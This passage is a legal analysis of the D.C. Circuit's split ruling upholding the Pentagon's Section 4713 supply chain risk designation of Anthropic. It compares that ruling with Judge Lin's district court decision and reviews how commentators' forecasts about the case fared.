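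## Why the D.C. Circuit accepted the defense

Lin could not review the Section 4713 designation because Congress had given only the D.C. Circuit the power to hear challenges to it. There the government defended Hegseth's decision before Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, relying on much of the evidence that had failed in San Francisco. The government won two to one on September 25. The majority decided that Section 4713 did not require the government to show that Anthropic was a likely saboteur, and it did not find that Anthropic was one.

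### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress wrote Section 4713 in 2018 for any agency head to use. Its wording largely matches Section 3252's, but the D.C. Circuit decided much of the case based on the few words that differ.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
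| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" a system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" a product's function, use or operation |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
| Finding about alternatives | Less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision, except in urgent cases |
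| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

"Any person" plainly includes an American company with good intentions, so the government no longer had to call Anthropic an adversary. "Manipulate" is more ambiguous than "subvert". It can mean operating something, as a pilot manipulates the controls of an aircraft, or deceiving someone, as a swindler manipulates his victims. The judges disagreed about which meaning Congress intended.

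Section 4713 gives the supplier better procedural protection. An agency head may "temporarily delay" notice to the supplier only if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, and must then give it "as soon as practicable". Hegseth relied on this exception.

### The order of April 8

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend the designation while the case continued. In its April order, the court compared the harms instead of assessing Anthropic's chances of winning, because the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which the judges had found almost no precedent.

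The panel treated Anthropic's harms, including the constitutional ones, as mainly financial. It reasoned that a hearing before the exclusion would have helped the company only as a way to keep profitable contracts.

Amodei's statements also hurt Anthropic's case. He wrote publicly on March 5 that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. In his message to employees, he said that the public and the media "see us as the heroes" and that Anthropic was second in the app store. The panel took these remarks as some evidence that the company had profited from its refusal, though it still expected Anthropic to suffer significant losses.

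On the government's side, the panel listed several reasons why it would be a serious imposition to prolong the military's use of Claude during a war:

- Anthropic had ruled out uses that the Department considered essential.
- The Department depended on Anthropic for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards.
- The two sides had recently disagreed about what the existing usage policy allowed.
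- Amodei had accused the Department of "just straight up lies".

Lin later gave no weight to Amodei's message about lies, because she saw no sign that officials knew of it when Hegseth signed the designation. The April panel had a better reason to consider it, because the panel was asking whether the two sides could still work together, which did not depend on when officials had read the message.

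The order's weak point is its assumption that a suspension would have made the Department keep using Claude. Anthropic had accepted that the Department could stop using Claude, and Lin's injunction two weeks earlier expressly allowed it to. The panel may have been thinking of contractors, since without the designation the Department would have had to remove Claude from their products another way. That would have been slower, but a much smaller burden than having a court choose the military's AI supplier.

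The panel also told both sides to answer three questions in their briefs. Two concerned whether the court could hear the case, since Congress had allowed review only of specific procurement actions. The third was whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" the Department received them or their updates. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Lin had treated the same factual issue as decisive. But she found that Anthropic could not access a model already running on military systems, while the panel also asked about the period before delivery. That made it much easier for the government to give a useful answer, since nobody doubts that Anthropic controls how it trains Claude.

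### The argument on May 19

Kelly Dunbar argued for Anthropic and Sharon Swingle for the government, with 15 minutes each. According to Bloomberg Government, Dunbar said that the government could decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, and that Hegseth had a duty to look for something less intrusive than a designation that damaged the company's reputation.

This is a strong argument about direct purchases, but it does not deal with Claude inside contractors' products.

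Katsas and Rao repeatedly raised Claude's unpredictability and the Department's lack of trust in its maker. Their concern differed from Michael's warning about a hostile supplier, because a model that "might not work" as the government wants, in Katsas's words, is a problem even if the supplier is honest. Henderson objected to the designation. According to Wang's *Anthropic v. Hegseth and DOD at the D.C. Circuit*, the judges also asked whether they had authority to review the designation and how a court could give a fixed answer about such a fast-changing technology.

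Reporters disagreed about how the argument had gone. Bloomberg Government described the court as skeptical of Anthropic, while Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* predicted that the government would lose. Bloomberg Government was right about the two judges who later formed the majority.

Two days after the argument, the panel ordered more briefs. On June 3, Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation, and the company filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first on June 24. According to the D.C. Circuit docket, Henderson would have denied the request for another round of briefs. The June 3 refusal was important because it helped the government on the question of notice.

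### How a refusal became a risk

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He concluded that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk that Section 4713 covers. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. "Any person" can create a supply chain risk, including a well-meaning American supplier.
2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it manipulates how the product works.
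3. When Claude refuses a task, it denies the user one of its functions.
4. The Department therefore faced a risk that someone would manipulate Claude so as to deny its function.

The majority wrote that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

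Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own descriptions of its work. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company had blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and quoted Amodei's statement that training on the constitution gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic usually presents this training as a reason to trust Claude, but it may concern a commander who needs a tool to do what he asks.

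The majority added that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". It also relied on an Anthropic executive's questioning of a military use of Claude. It said this had left the Department unsure whether the model would perform "as needed and intended".

This theory avoids the worst problems in the government's San Francisco case because it doesn't require a kill switch, a hidden flaw or any evidence of bad intentions. When Anthropic said that it could not access a deployed model, the majority answered that the company shapes each new version in training and that the Department cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Lin had thought it enough that the Department could test each new version and decline it. The majority was thinking about a military that needs the newest models for years, and declining updates does little to meet that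 need.

But the theory applies to every serious AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government had also conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. If training a model to refuse requests makes its developer a supply chain risk, the Secretary can exclude almost any developer. He would only have to find that the exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available.

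The risk the majority described also does not match the dispute that caused the designation. Accepting "all lawful uses" would not have changed Claude's training, so the model would have refused the same requests. The best reply is that Anthropic's refusal to accept the term was evidence of how it would train later versions. A supplier willing to give up its military contracts over two principles might well openly build those principles into its next model.

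Anthropic can also complain that the court upheld a milder accusation than the one Michael had made. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court may uphold an agency's decision only for reasons the agency itself gave. The majority left out Michael's accusation of malice, but it took its reasons from his memo, which also mentioned the company's refusal of the contract term and its ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights.

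### A "clean break"

Section 4713 required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The majority accepted his finding, writing that he had chosen "a clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor.

That is a sensible reason for a broad exclusion. A large contractor may use Claude in hundreds of places, and the Department would otherwise have to learn about each one before deciding whether it was dangerous. This reason also closely resembles the argument about subcontractors that Lin refused to consider because Michael had not made it in his memo.

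Both statutes require the same finding, so their different wording does not explain why the two courts treated it differently. Lin wanted evidence that somebody had considered the alternatives before Hegseth signed, while the majority was satisfied that the choice was reasonable. The majority's approach gives an agency much more freedom, since a lawyer can nearly always find a reason why a partial measure would be slower or less certain than a complete one.

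The opinion defers to the Secretary mostly on questions of risk. Katsas decided for himself what "manipulate" means, as judges normally do with a statute, but left it to the Secretary to judge how much risk a new technology posed and how much was too much. He concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted on the D.C. Circuit case page). The majority had read the definition so broadly that a court had little left to check.

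### Notice after the decision

Anthropic argued that no urgency justified skipping the advance notice that Section 4713 requires. The majority held that any error was harmless. The Department had sent a supplemental notice with its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had rejected the response on June 3. Because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier one would have helped.

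This answer depends on events that played no part in Lin's reasoning. When the government asked her to excuse its procedural errors, she declined to guess what Hegseth might have done with better information. The D.C. Circuit did not have to guess, because it could consider an actual refusal.

But the refusal is only modest evidence that earlier notice would have made no difference. By June, Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, signed the designation and defended it in two courts for three months, so he had strong reasons not to change his mind. Before February 27, he could have accepted a correction about how Claude works without admitting a mistake.

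The majority also rejected the Fifth Amendment claim, holding that the need to act quickly allowed the Department to hear from Anthropic after it acted. Lin had found no emergency on much the same facts.

The ruling is also in tension with *Hesai*, which a different panel of the same court had decided five weeks earlier. That panel required a specific explanation of the harm that advance notice would do. But it left Hesai on the list and told the Secretary to hear the company's response, and Anthropic had already received that much by June. *Hesai* therefore supports Anthropic's argument that the Department should have warned it, but is weaker support for canceling the designation.

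### The contract as the cause

The majority agreed with Anthropic that the First Amendment protected its advocacy about AI and that the exclusion was a serious penalty. It rejected the First Amendment claim because it could "discern no causal connection between the two" (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had still given it a contract worth up to $200 million and tried to expand the relationship. Negotiations continued after Amodei's long essay in January 2026. The Department acted only after he had refused the contract term for the last time.

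The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults. It wrote that such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for deciding whether an official acted lawfully, and noted that Hegseth had also complained in the same post about access to the models and a "veto" over operations. It concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual."

Lin had found retaliation based on the same post and nearly the same timeline, partly because she and the majority considered somewhat different speech. The majority described the speech as support for "greater governmental regulation of AI technology", which the Department had tolerated for years. Lin also considered Anthropic's decision to take this dispute to the public, and the Department had much less of a record of tolerating that.

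For the designation alone, the majority's account is at least as plausible as Lin's, because Hegseth threatened the designation in private and offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. But the timeline does not explain why the Michael memo listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons to distrust the company. Because the majority found no causal connection at all between those statements and the Department's action, it did not have to ask whether the Department would have acted the same way without them, or apply the *Pickering* test.

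### Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute. Her main argument was that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words listed before it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On that reading, Anthropic's training does not qualify, because the company tells its customers about it.

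The list gives Henderson's reading considerable support. If "manipulate" includes any change that stops a product from doing something, it is hard to see why Congress also mentioned sabotage, since a saboteur always manipulates the product. Defenders of the majority's reading can answer that Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", and that "extract data" does not obviously require a bad motive. Both readings are possible, but Henderson's gives the specific words more independent meaning.

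Henderson also wrote that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The government can always tell a supplier to accept its terms or lose the contract. She was concerned that the majority had added a much larger penalty, under which a supplier that refuses also loses its place in other companies' products and is given a label meant for saboteurs.

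Finally, she concluded that Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. On her reading, the Department could not use Section 4713 when a contractor openly blocks its product from doing lawful military tasks. The Department could still stop buying the product and write contracts that keep it out of other suppliers' work, but this would take longer, and the majority thought Hegseth was entitled to avoid that delay.

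Henderson did not reach the First Amendment claim because she thought the statute settled the case. The vote on that claim was therefore two to nothing, and her view of the statute does not mean she agreed with Lin about retaliation.

### Where the two courts actually conflict

Lin began her August opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California by calling the government's record "slim", but four weeks later the majority found "ample support". Most of this difference comes from the statutes. Lin was looking for evidence that an adversary might commit sabotage, while the majority was looking for evidence that a product might not do what its user wanted. Claude's refusals at the CDC are poor evidence of sabotage but good evidence of an unwanted refusal. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

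The courts differed partly because they had different measures and evidence before them. Lin was judging a campaign that included a government-wide ban and an order to private companies. Those measures went so far beyond military security that they cast doubt on every official explanation. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing one designation limited to the Department's own supply chain, and it had Hegseth's written refusal to reconsider.

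The courts disagree about why Hegseth acted, whether he had to act before hearing from Anthropic, and how seriously he had to consider alternatives. They also interpret the executive's question about a military operation differently. The majority described a "dispute" over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude, though it noted Anthropic's suggestion that there had been a misunderstanding. Lin described an unrecorded question, followed by Amodei's assurance that the company had no objection. Lin's description is closer to the evidence, but the majority's reasoning didn't require a real threat, because a misunderstanding can also leave an official uncertain about a supplier.

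### Which designation is in force

Of the designations under Sections 3252 and 4713, only the one under Section 4713 stands. It binds the Department and its contractors. The Department may refuse to buy from Anthropic and bar its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on the Department's work. Those contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers.

Losing Section 3252 made little practical difference to the Department because Section 4713 covers information technology more generally. The Department can use the surviving designation to keep Claude out of ordinary office software as well as national security systems. Hegseth's decision does not bind other agencies, though the head of any agency could make a similar one. Each would have to make its own findings and, unless the matter was urgent, hear from Anthropic first.

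Some contractors may go further than the designation requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company that uses the same staff and software for military and civilian work may find this cheaper than separating the two. Anthropic can therefore lose business that the designation does not legally affect.

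### The request for rehearing and the Ninth Circuit appeal

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court decisions, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's August judgment.

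The claimed conflict with Lin is weak on the meaning of "supply chain risk", because the two courts read different definitions. It is stronger on retaliation and due process, because both courts apply the same Constitution. Anthropic's best argument for a rehearing is probably the breadth of the majority's rule. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that Congress's discussions of the law suggest a narrower set of threats than the dictionary meaning the majority relied on.

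A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a rehearing. Full courts rarely agree to one, but Morse expected this court to. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20. If the judges grant it, they will ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment. The designation would probably remain in force during the rehearing, since the court refused to suspend it in April.

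In the Ninth Circuit, the government's appeal of the March preliminary injunction remains on hold until the D.C. Circuit case ends.

That appeal may no longer matter much, because Lin's permanent injunction has replaced the preliminary one. To overturn her August ruling, the government must appeal separately, generally within 60 days of the judgment. It is not clear whether it has done so. If the Ninth Circuit reviews that ruling, the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713 will not bind it, and it could affirm Lin on Section 3252 without contradicting the D.C. Circuit majority.

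## How commentators judged the government's case

On March 6, before Anthropic had sued, Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported that legal scholars thought the company would win. They were right about San Francisco and, so far, wrong about the D.C. Circuit. One reason is that many commentators were judging the strength of the government's arguments, but the outcome also depended on the statute, the judges and what Anthropic was asking for.

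### A forecast on the first business day

Michael Endrias, a law student at Howard University, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made one of the boldest forecasts. On March 2, the Monday after the posts, their *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (2026) called the government's position "close to untenable". Rozenshtein also told an interviewer that the administration faced an uphill battle, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed for Understanding AI* (2026).

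Some commentators read "adversary" in Section 3252 to mean a hostile actor, thought the posts revealed a wish to punish Anthropic, and doubted that Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures. They also noted that federal procurement rules forbid excluding a contractor as punishment. Several of these objections reappeared in Judge Lin's August ruling.

Commentators also thought the contractor ban could deprive Anthropic of suppliers as well as customers. Amazon and Google, which supply the cloud computing Anthropic needs to run its models, are both defense contractors. Read literally, the ban would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Congress had passed a law to impose a comparable restriction on the Chinese company Huawei. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the Anthropic ban.

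Endrias and Rozenshtein also argued from the government's treatment of OpenAI. The day after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own classified contract with the Department and claimed three red lines, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits were real, the government was punishing Anthropic for something it accepted from a competitor. But Endrias and Rozenshtein warned that OpenAI's terms might amount to little more than "all lawful use", because those terms were tied to laws and policies that the government could change. In that case, the government could fairly say that the two companies had offered different things.

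Commentators were less convincing when they called the case a strong candidate for the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives officials a power of great national importance. In February the Supreme Court had rejected Trump's use of an emergency statute to impose tariffs, and three justices had relied on that doctrine. The designation is narrower than tariffs, which affect the whole economy, because it shuts one supplier out of one department's work.

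They conceded in their article that the government had "a real argument about reliability", because a supplier that can restrict uses during an operation creates "a single point of failure" whatever its intentions. But they dismissed the argument as irrelevant to Section 3252, which is about sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority later accepted a version of the argument under Section 4713.

Endrias and Rozenshtein guessed from the lack of notice that Hegseth was using Section 3252. The next day, he signed designations under both Section 3252 and the 2018 Act. They had also discussed the 2018 Act, arguing that Congress had been thinking of foreign-controlled companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky. Frazier made a similar argument in October.

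Still, they had reason to be less confident. They acknowledged that no court had ever interpreted either statute, and that the only publicly reported use of either was a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. With so little precedent, a court could choose among several reasonable readings.

Rozenshtein has since taken leave from Minnesota to join Anthropic's technical staff, according to LawAI's *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein*. His biography in the March 2 article lists no connection to the company, but his later job is relevant to how readers weigh his opinions.

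### Mowshowitz on the March 17 brief

Zvi Mowshowitz was much ruder. He wrote in *Anthropic vs. DoW #5* that the government's arguments were going to be "terrible no matter what", given the facts and the people directing the lawyers. His post mixes legal and moral objections, which fared differently.

Mowshowitz thought the government's lawyers should have defended a narrow position. He argued that if the government only wanted to stop buying Claude and keep it out of the Department's own projects, it had no reason to oppose an injunction against the broader measures, and that if it wanted to do more damage, Anthropic badly needed the injunction.

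Mowshowitz's advice to argue a narrow case was good for San Francisco, where the breadth of the three measures made Lin doubt the official reasons for all three. Hamilton gave up the contractor ban at the hearing a week later, which suggests that the Justice Department had noticed the problem. The government did have a narrow case in the D.C. Circuit, but because Congress had sent only the Section 4713 designation to that court.

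Mowshowitz also objected that the government's reasoning would apply to every AI company with ethical restrictions, and warned that if the government won, officials could threaten them all with the same treatment. He was right about how far the reasoning extends, and the government later conceded much of the point. That breadth did not always hurt the government in court. Lin treated it as a reason to reject the government's reading of Section 3252, but the D.C. Circuit majority adopted a reading of Section 4713 that covers nearly every AI developer.

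The technology trade group CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shared some of his worry after that ruling. It argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

Mowshowitz said less about the claim that Anthropic wanted "operational control" over the military. He was incredulous that lawyers had put it in a brief but did not go through the evidence. The evidence mostly supports him, although Michael's story about exceptions by telephone gives the claim some basis. Mowshowitz could not have considered that story, because Michael did not tell it until March 24.

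His complaint about the sealed vendor report was reasonable, but he had not read the assessment and was guessing when he called it "no doubt absurd". Lin, who had read it, said only that it did not support the risks the Department relied on, which is a milder criticism but more useful to Anthropic.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic "very obviously" should get an injunction, but he noted that the standard for relief before judgment is much higher than the standard for winning the case, and wrote that the request "could go either way".

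He also expected the government to ignore an injunction as far as it could, but the government told Lin it was complying. He wrote in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* that her March opinion was among the most "forceful, devastating" he had ever seen.

### How hard an injunction would be to win

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser whose phrase "attempted corporate murder" Lin mentioned at the hearing, sympathized with Anthropic and thought the government was wrong. But he too warned that an injunction would be difficult to get, according to Mowshowitz.

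Rozenshtein, in comments that Mowshowitz quoted, gave the most useful explanation of why the outcome of the request was uncertain. On the merits, he said that nobody seriously disputed the government's right to refuse Anthropic's services, and that it could probably also keep contractors from using Claude on particular government projects. He doubted that it could impose a blanket designation, because that would "displace the whole complex edifice of procurement law". Congress and the agencies have written detailed rules for choosing and excluding suppliers, which would mean little if an official could avoid them by declaring a security risk.

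On the injunction he saw an argument for each side:

- If the contractor ban was no longer a threat, Anthropic's survival was not at stake, so a court might not think emergency relief necessary.
- Even with the designation blocked, the government could cancel individual contracts, so an injunction would do little harm to national security.

Lin relied on the second of these arguments. Her order let the Department stop using Claude, so she gave no weight to the danger of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit came nearer to the first in April, when it described Anthropic's financial risk as relatively contained and refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. Rozenshtein was commenting on the San Francisco request, but his uncertainty also fit the split between the two courts rather well.

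The surviving designation is also closer to what he thought lawful than to what he feared. It keeps Claude out of the Department's work but lets contractors use it elsewhere. He objected to doing this all at once and outside the normal rules.

Commentators disagreed about how much even a narrow designation would hurt Anthropic. In a March post, *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, Mowshowitz called the formal notice illegal but said it "won't be too disruptive". Later that month he called a narrow designation "big trouble", after Ball pointed out that companies make many products, including the iPhone, in fulfillment of defense contracts. Anthropic's growth in the spring, while the Section 4713 designation was in force, fits his first judgment better. But contractors may have been waiting for the courts, and the September ruling gives them more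 reason to act.

### The comparison with debarment

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, compared the designation with debarment, the ordinary way to exclude an untrustworthy company from federal contracts. As Mowshowitz summarized her argument, a company facing debarment gets notice and a chance to respond, a decision by an official insulated from political pressure, and judicial review. The designation came from Hegseth, a cabinet secretary who had already announced the result on social media.

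Tillipman's comparison weakens the case for the President's order, which had the effect of a government-wide debarment with none of the procedure. It also explains why Lin found it so easy to rule for Anthropic on due process. The comparison works less well against the Section 4713 designation, because Congress created a second route in 2018 with its own notice rule and an exception for urgent cases. The government could answer that it had used that route. Whether the matter was urgent enough for the exception is a harder question, which the D.C. Circuit majority mostly avoided by calling any error harmless.

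Criticism that the Department had bypassed ordinary methods continued into the spring. In May, Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, wrote that the Department had used a rare power when it could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through normal procurement.

Tillipman also worried about the government's broader bargaining position. The General Services Administration had proposed contract language that would give agencies an irrevocable license to use a commercial AI system for the length of a contract and stop suppliers from refusing outputs under their own safety rules. She asked what kind of business partner the government wanted to be. That is a policy question, because the government could treat suppliers badly without breaking any law.

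### The public defense of the government

Most of the government's public defenders argued about who should control military AI and said little about the statutes. The Department said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, and Michael told reporters much the same in February.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, gave a more developed version of this argument. Wiblin (2026) summarized it and tried to answer it in an episode of his podcast recorded the day after the March hearing. Luckey said that even a harmless-sounding term like "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the term is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets some say in those decisions, which Luckey thought belonged to elected leaders.

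Wiblin accepted that this might be a reasonable ground for ending the contract. But he thought Luckey was using "democracy" to mean both that elected leaders run the military and that a private company must do what they want. Only the first is a normal part of democratic government. He also cited a YouGov/*Economist* poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to favor letting the military use AI however it liked. The poll does not really address Luckey's argument, because he was defending the authority of elected officials whether or not their decisions are popular.

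Ball disagreed with people who thought "all lawful uses" was a harmless demand. He imagined a President Harris, elected in 2028, whose Department of Homeland Security uses AI to find social media posts it considers misinformation and report them to the platforms. The platforms' AI agents then remove the posts in seconds. Ball argued that recent Supreme Court decisions would make all of this lawful, and asked whether conservatives would want Elon Musk's company xAI to keep supplying the software. His example shows why a supplier might want limits stricter than the law, but a good reason for refusing a term does not oblige the government to keep buying.

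Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter *Stratechery*, defended the government's reaction with an argument about power. The newsletter's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs* summarizes his view that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate but its position was "intolerable". Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson reasoned that if the comparison was right, no government would let a private company control the technology on its own terms, so Anthropic had to submit or expect the state to try to destroy it.

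Wiblin replied that predicting what powerful people will do does not justify their doing it. He also doubted that Thompson had described the administration's real motive, because officials who feared private companies with nuclear-scale power would presumably propose rules for the whole industry, whereas these officials had singled out one company over contract terms. Neither Thompson nor Luckey offered much that a government lawyer could use in court, since Anthropic had already agreed that the Department could leave.

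The America First Policy Institute filed the only amicus brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In it, the institute argued that a supplier who can change a vital product, or limit its use, may endanger operations "even without an intent to sabotage". After Lin's August ruling, the institute's Joel Thayer agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he said that a company should not expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

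The word "adversary" in Section 3252 is an obstacle to Thayer's argument, but the majority accepted a very similar argument under Section 4713 four weeks after his statement. Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions it considered necessary, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Thayer had an obvious allegiance, but he identified the government's winning argument better than most of its critics did.

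Some defenders then overstated what the government had won. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, published on the conservative blog *Legal Insurrection*, Eastman (2026) wrote that the court had affirmed Hegseth's central point, which she described as the Pentagon's freedom not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic had conceded that freedom before it sued. The ruling matters because it also lets the Department exclude Anthropic from other companies' work for the military and call it a supply chain risk.

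### Forecasts and results

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Endrias and Rozenshtein, March 2 | Courts will reject the designation | Lin did. The D.C. Circuit upheld the one under Section 4713 |
| Mowshowitz and Rozenshtein, after March 17 | The San Francisco injunction could go either way | Lin granted it on March 26 |
| Ball, before the March 24 hearing | An injunction will be hard to win | Lin granted it, but the D.C. Circuit refused similar relief on April 8 |
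| Wiblin, March 25 | Anthropic will probably get an injunction within days | Lin granted it the next day |
| Morse, November 20 | The full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case | The request was still pending when he wrote |

Wiblin's correct forecast is less impressive because he recorded it after Lin had spent 90 minutes criticizing the government. Her ruling does not prove that commentators who expressed doubt before the hearing were wrong, since a careful forecaster should sometimes say that a case could go either way.

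The early forecasts of an Anthropic victory predicted the legal grounds better than the final outcome. Lin held that the company was not an "adversary", that the contractor ban had no legal basis and that the official reason was a pretext, much as Endrias and Rozenshtein had expected. The D.C. Circuit decided a case about a different definition, after the government had changed its emphasis, and did not say that the two commentators had misread Section 3252.

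That change was visible by May. Whitford (2026) reported that the Department's appeal brief relied on how opaque AI models are, how quickly developers change them and how far trust had broken down. At the argument on May 19, Katsas suggested that the lawyers "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and consider whether the model was unpredictable. Swingle, arguing for the government, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Both remarks appear in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

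Swingle's point is better than much of what the government argued in March. A military that builds its plans around Claude can worry, without suspecting sabotage, that Anthropic might object to more uses in the next contract. Mowshowitz's criticism of the March brief could be largely correct even though the government won in September, because the judges who ruled for the government did not need the brief's most implausible claims.

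The choice of judges also mattered. Bloomberg Government noted that Trump appointed both Katsas and Rao. Henderson read the same statute and record and would have ruled for Anthropic. An appointment is weak evidence of how a judge will decide a particular case, but commentators could not have learned even this much from reading the brief in March. Morse bases his forecast of a rehearing on the full court's record in earlier cases, so a lawyer could accept it and still think the majority read "manipulate" correctly.
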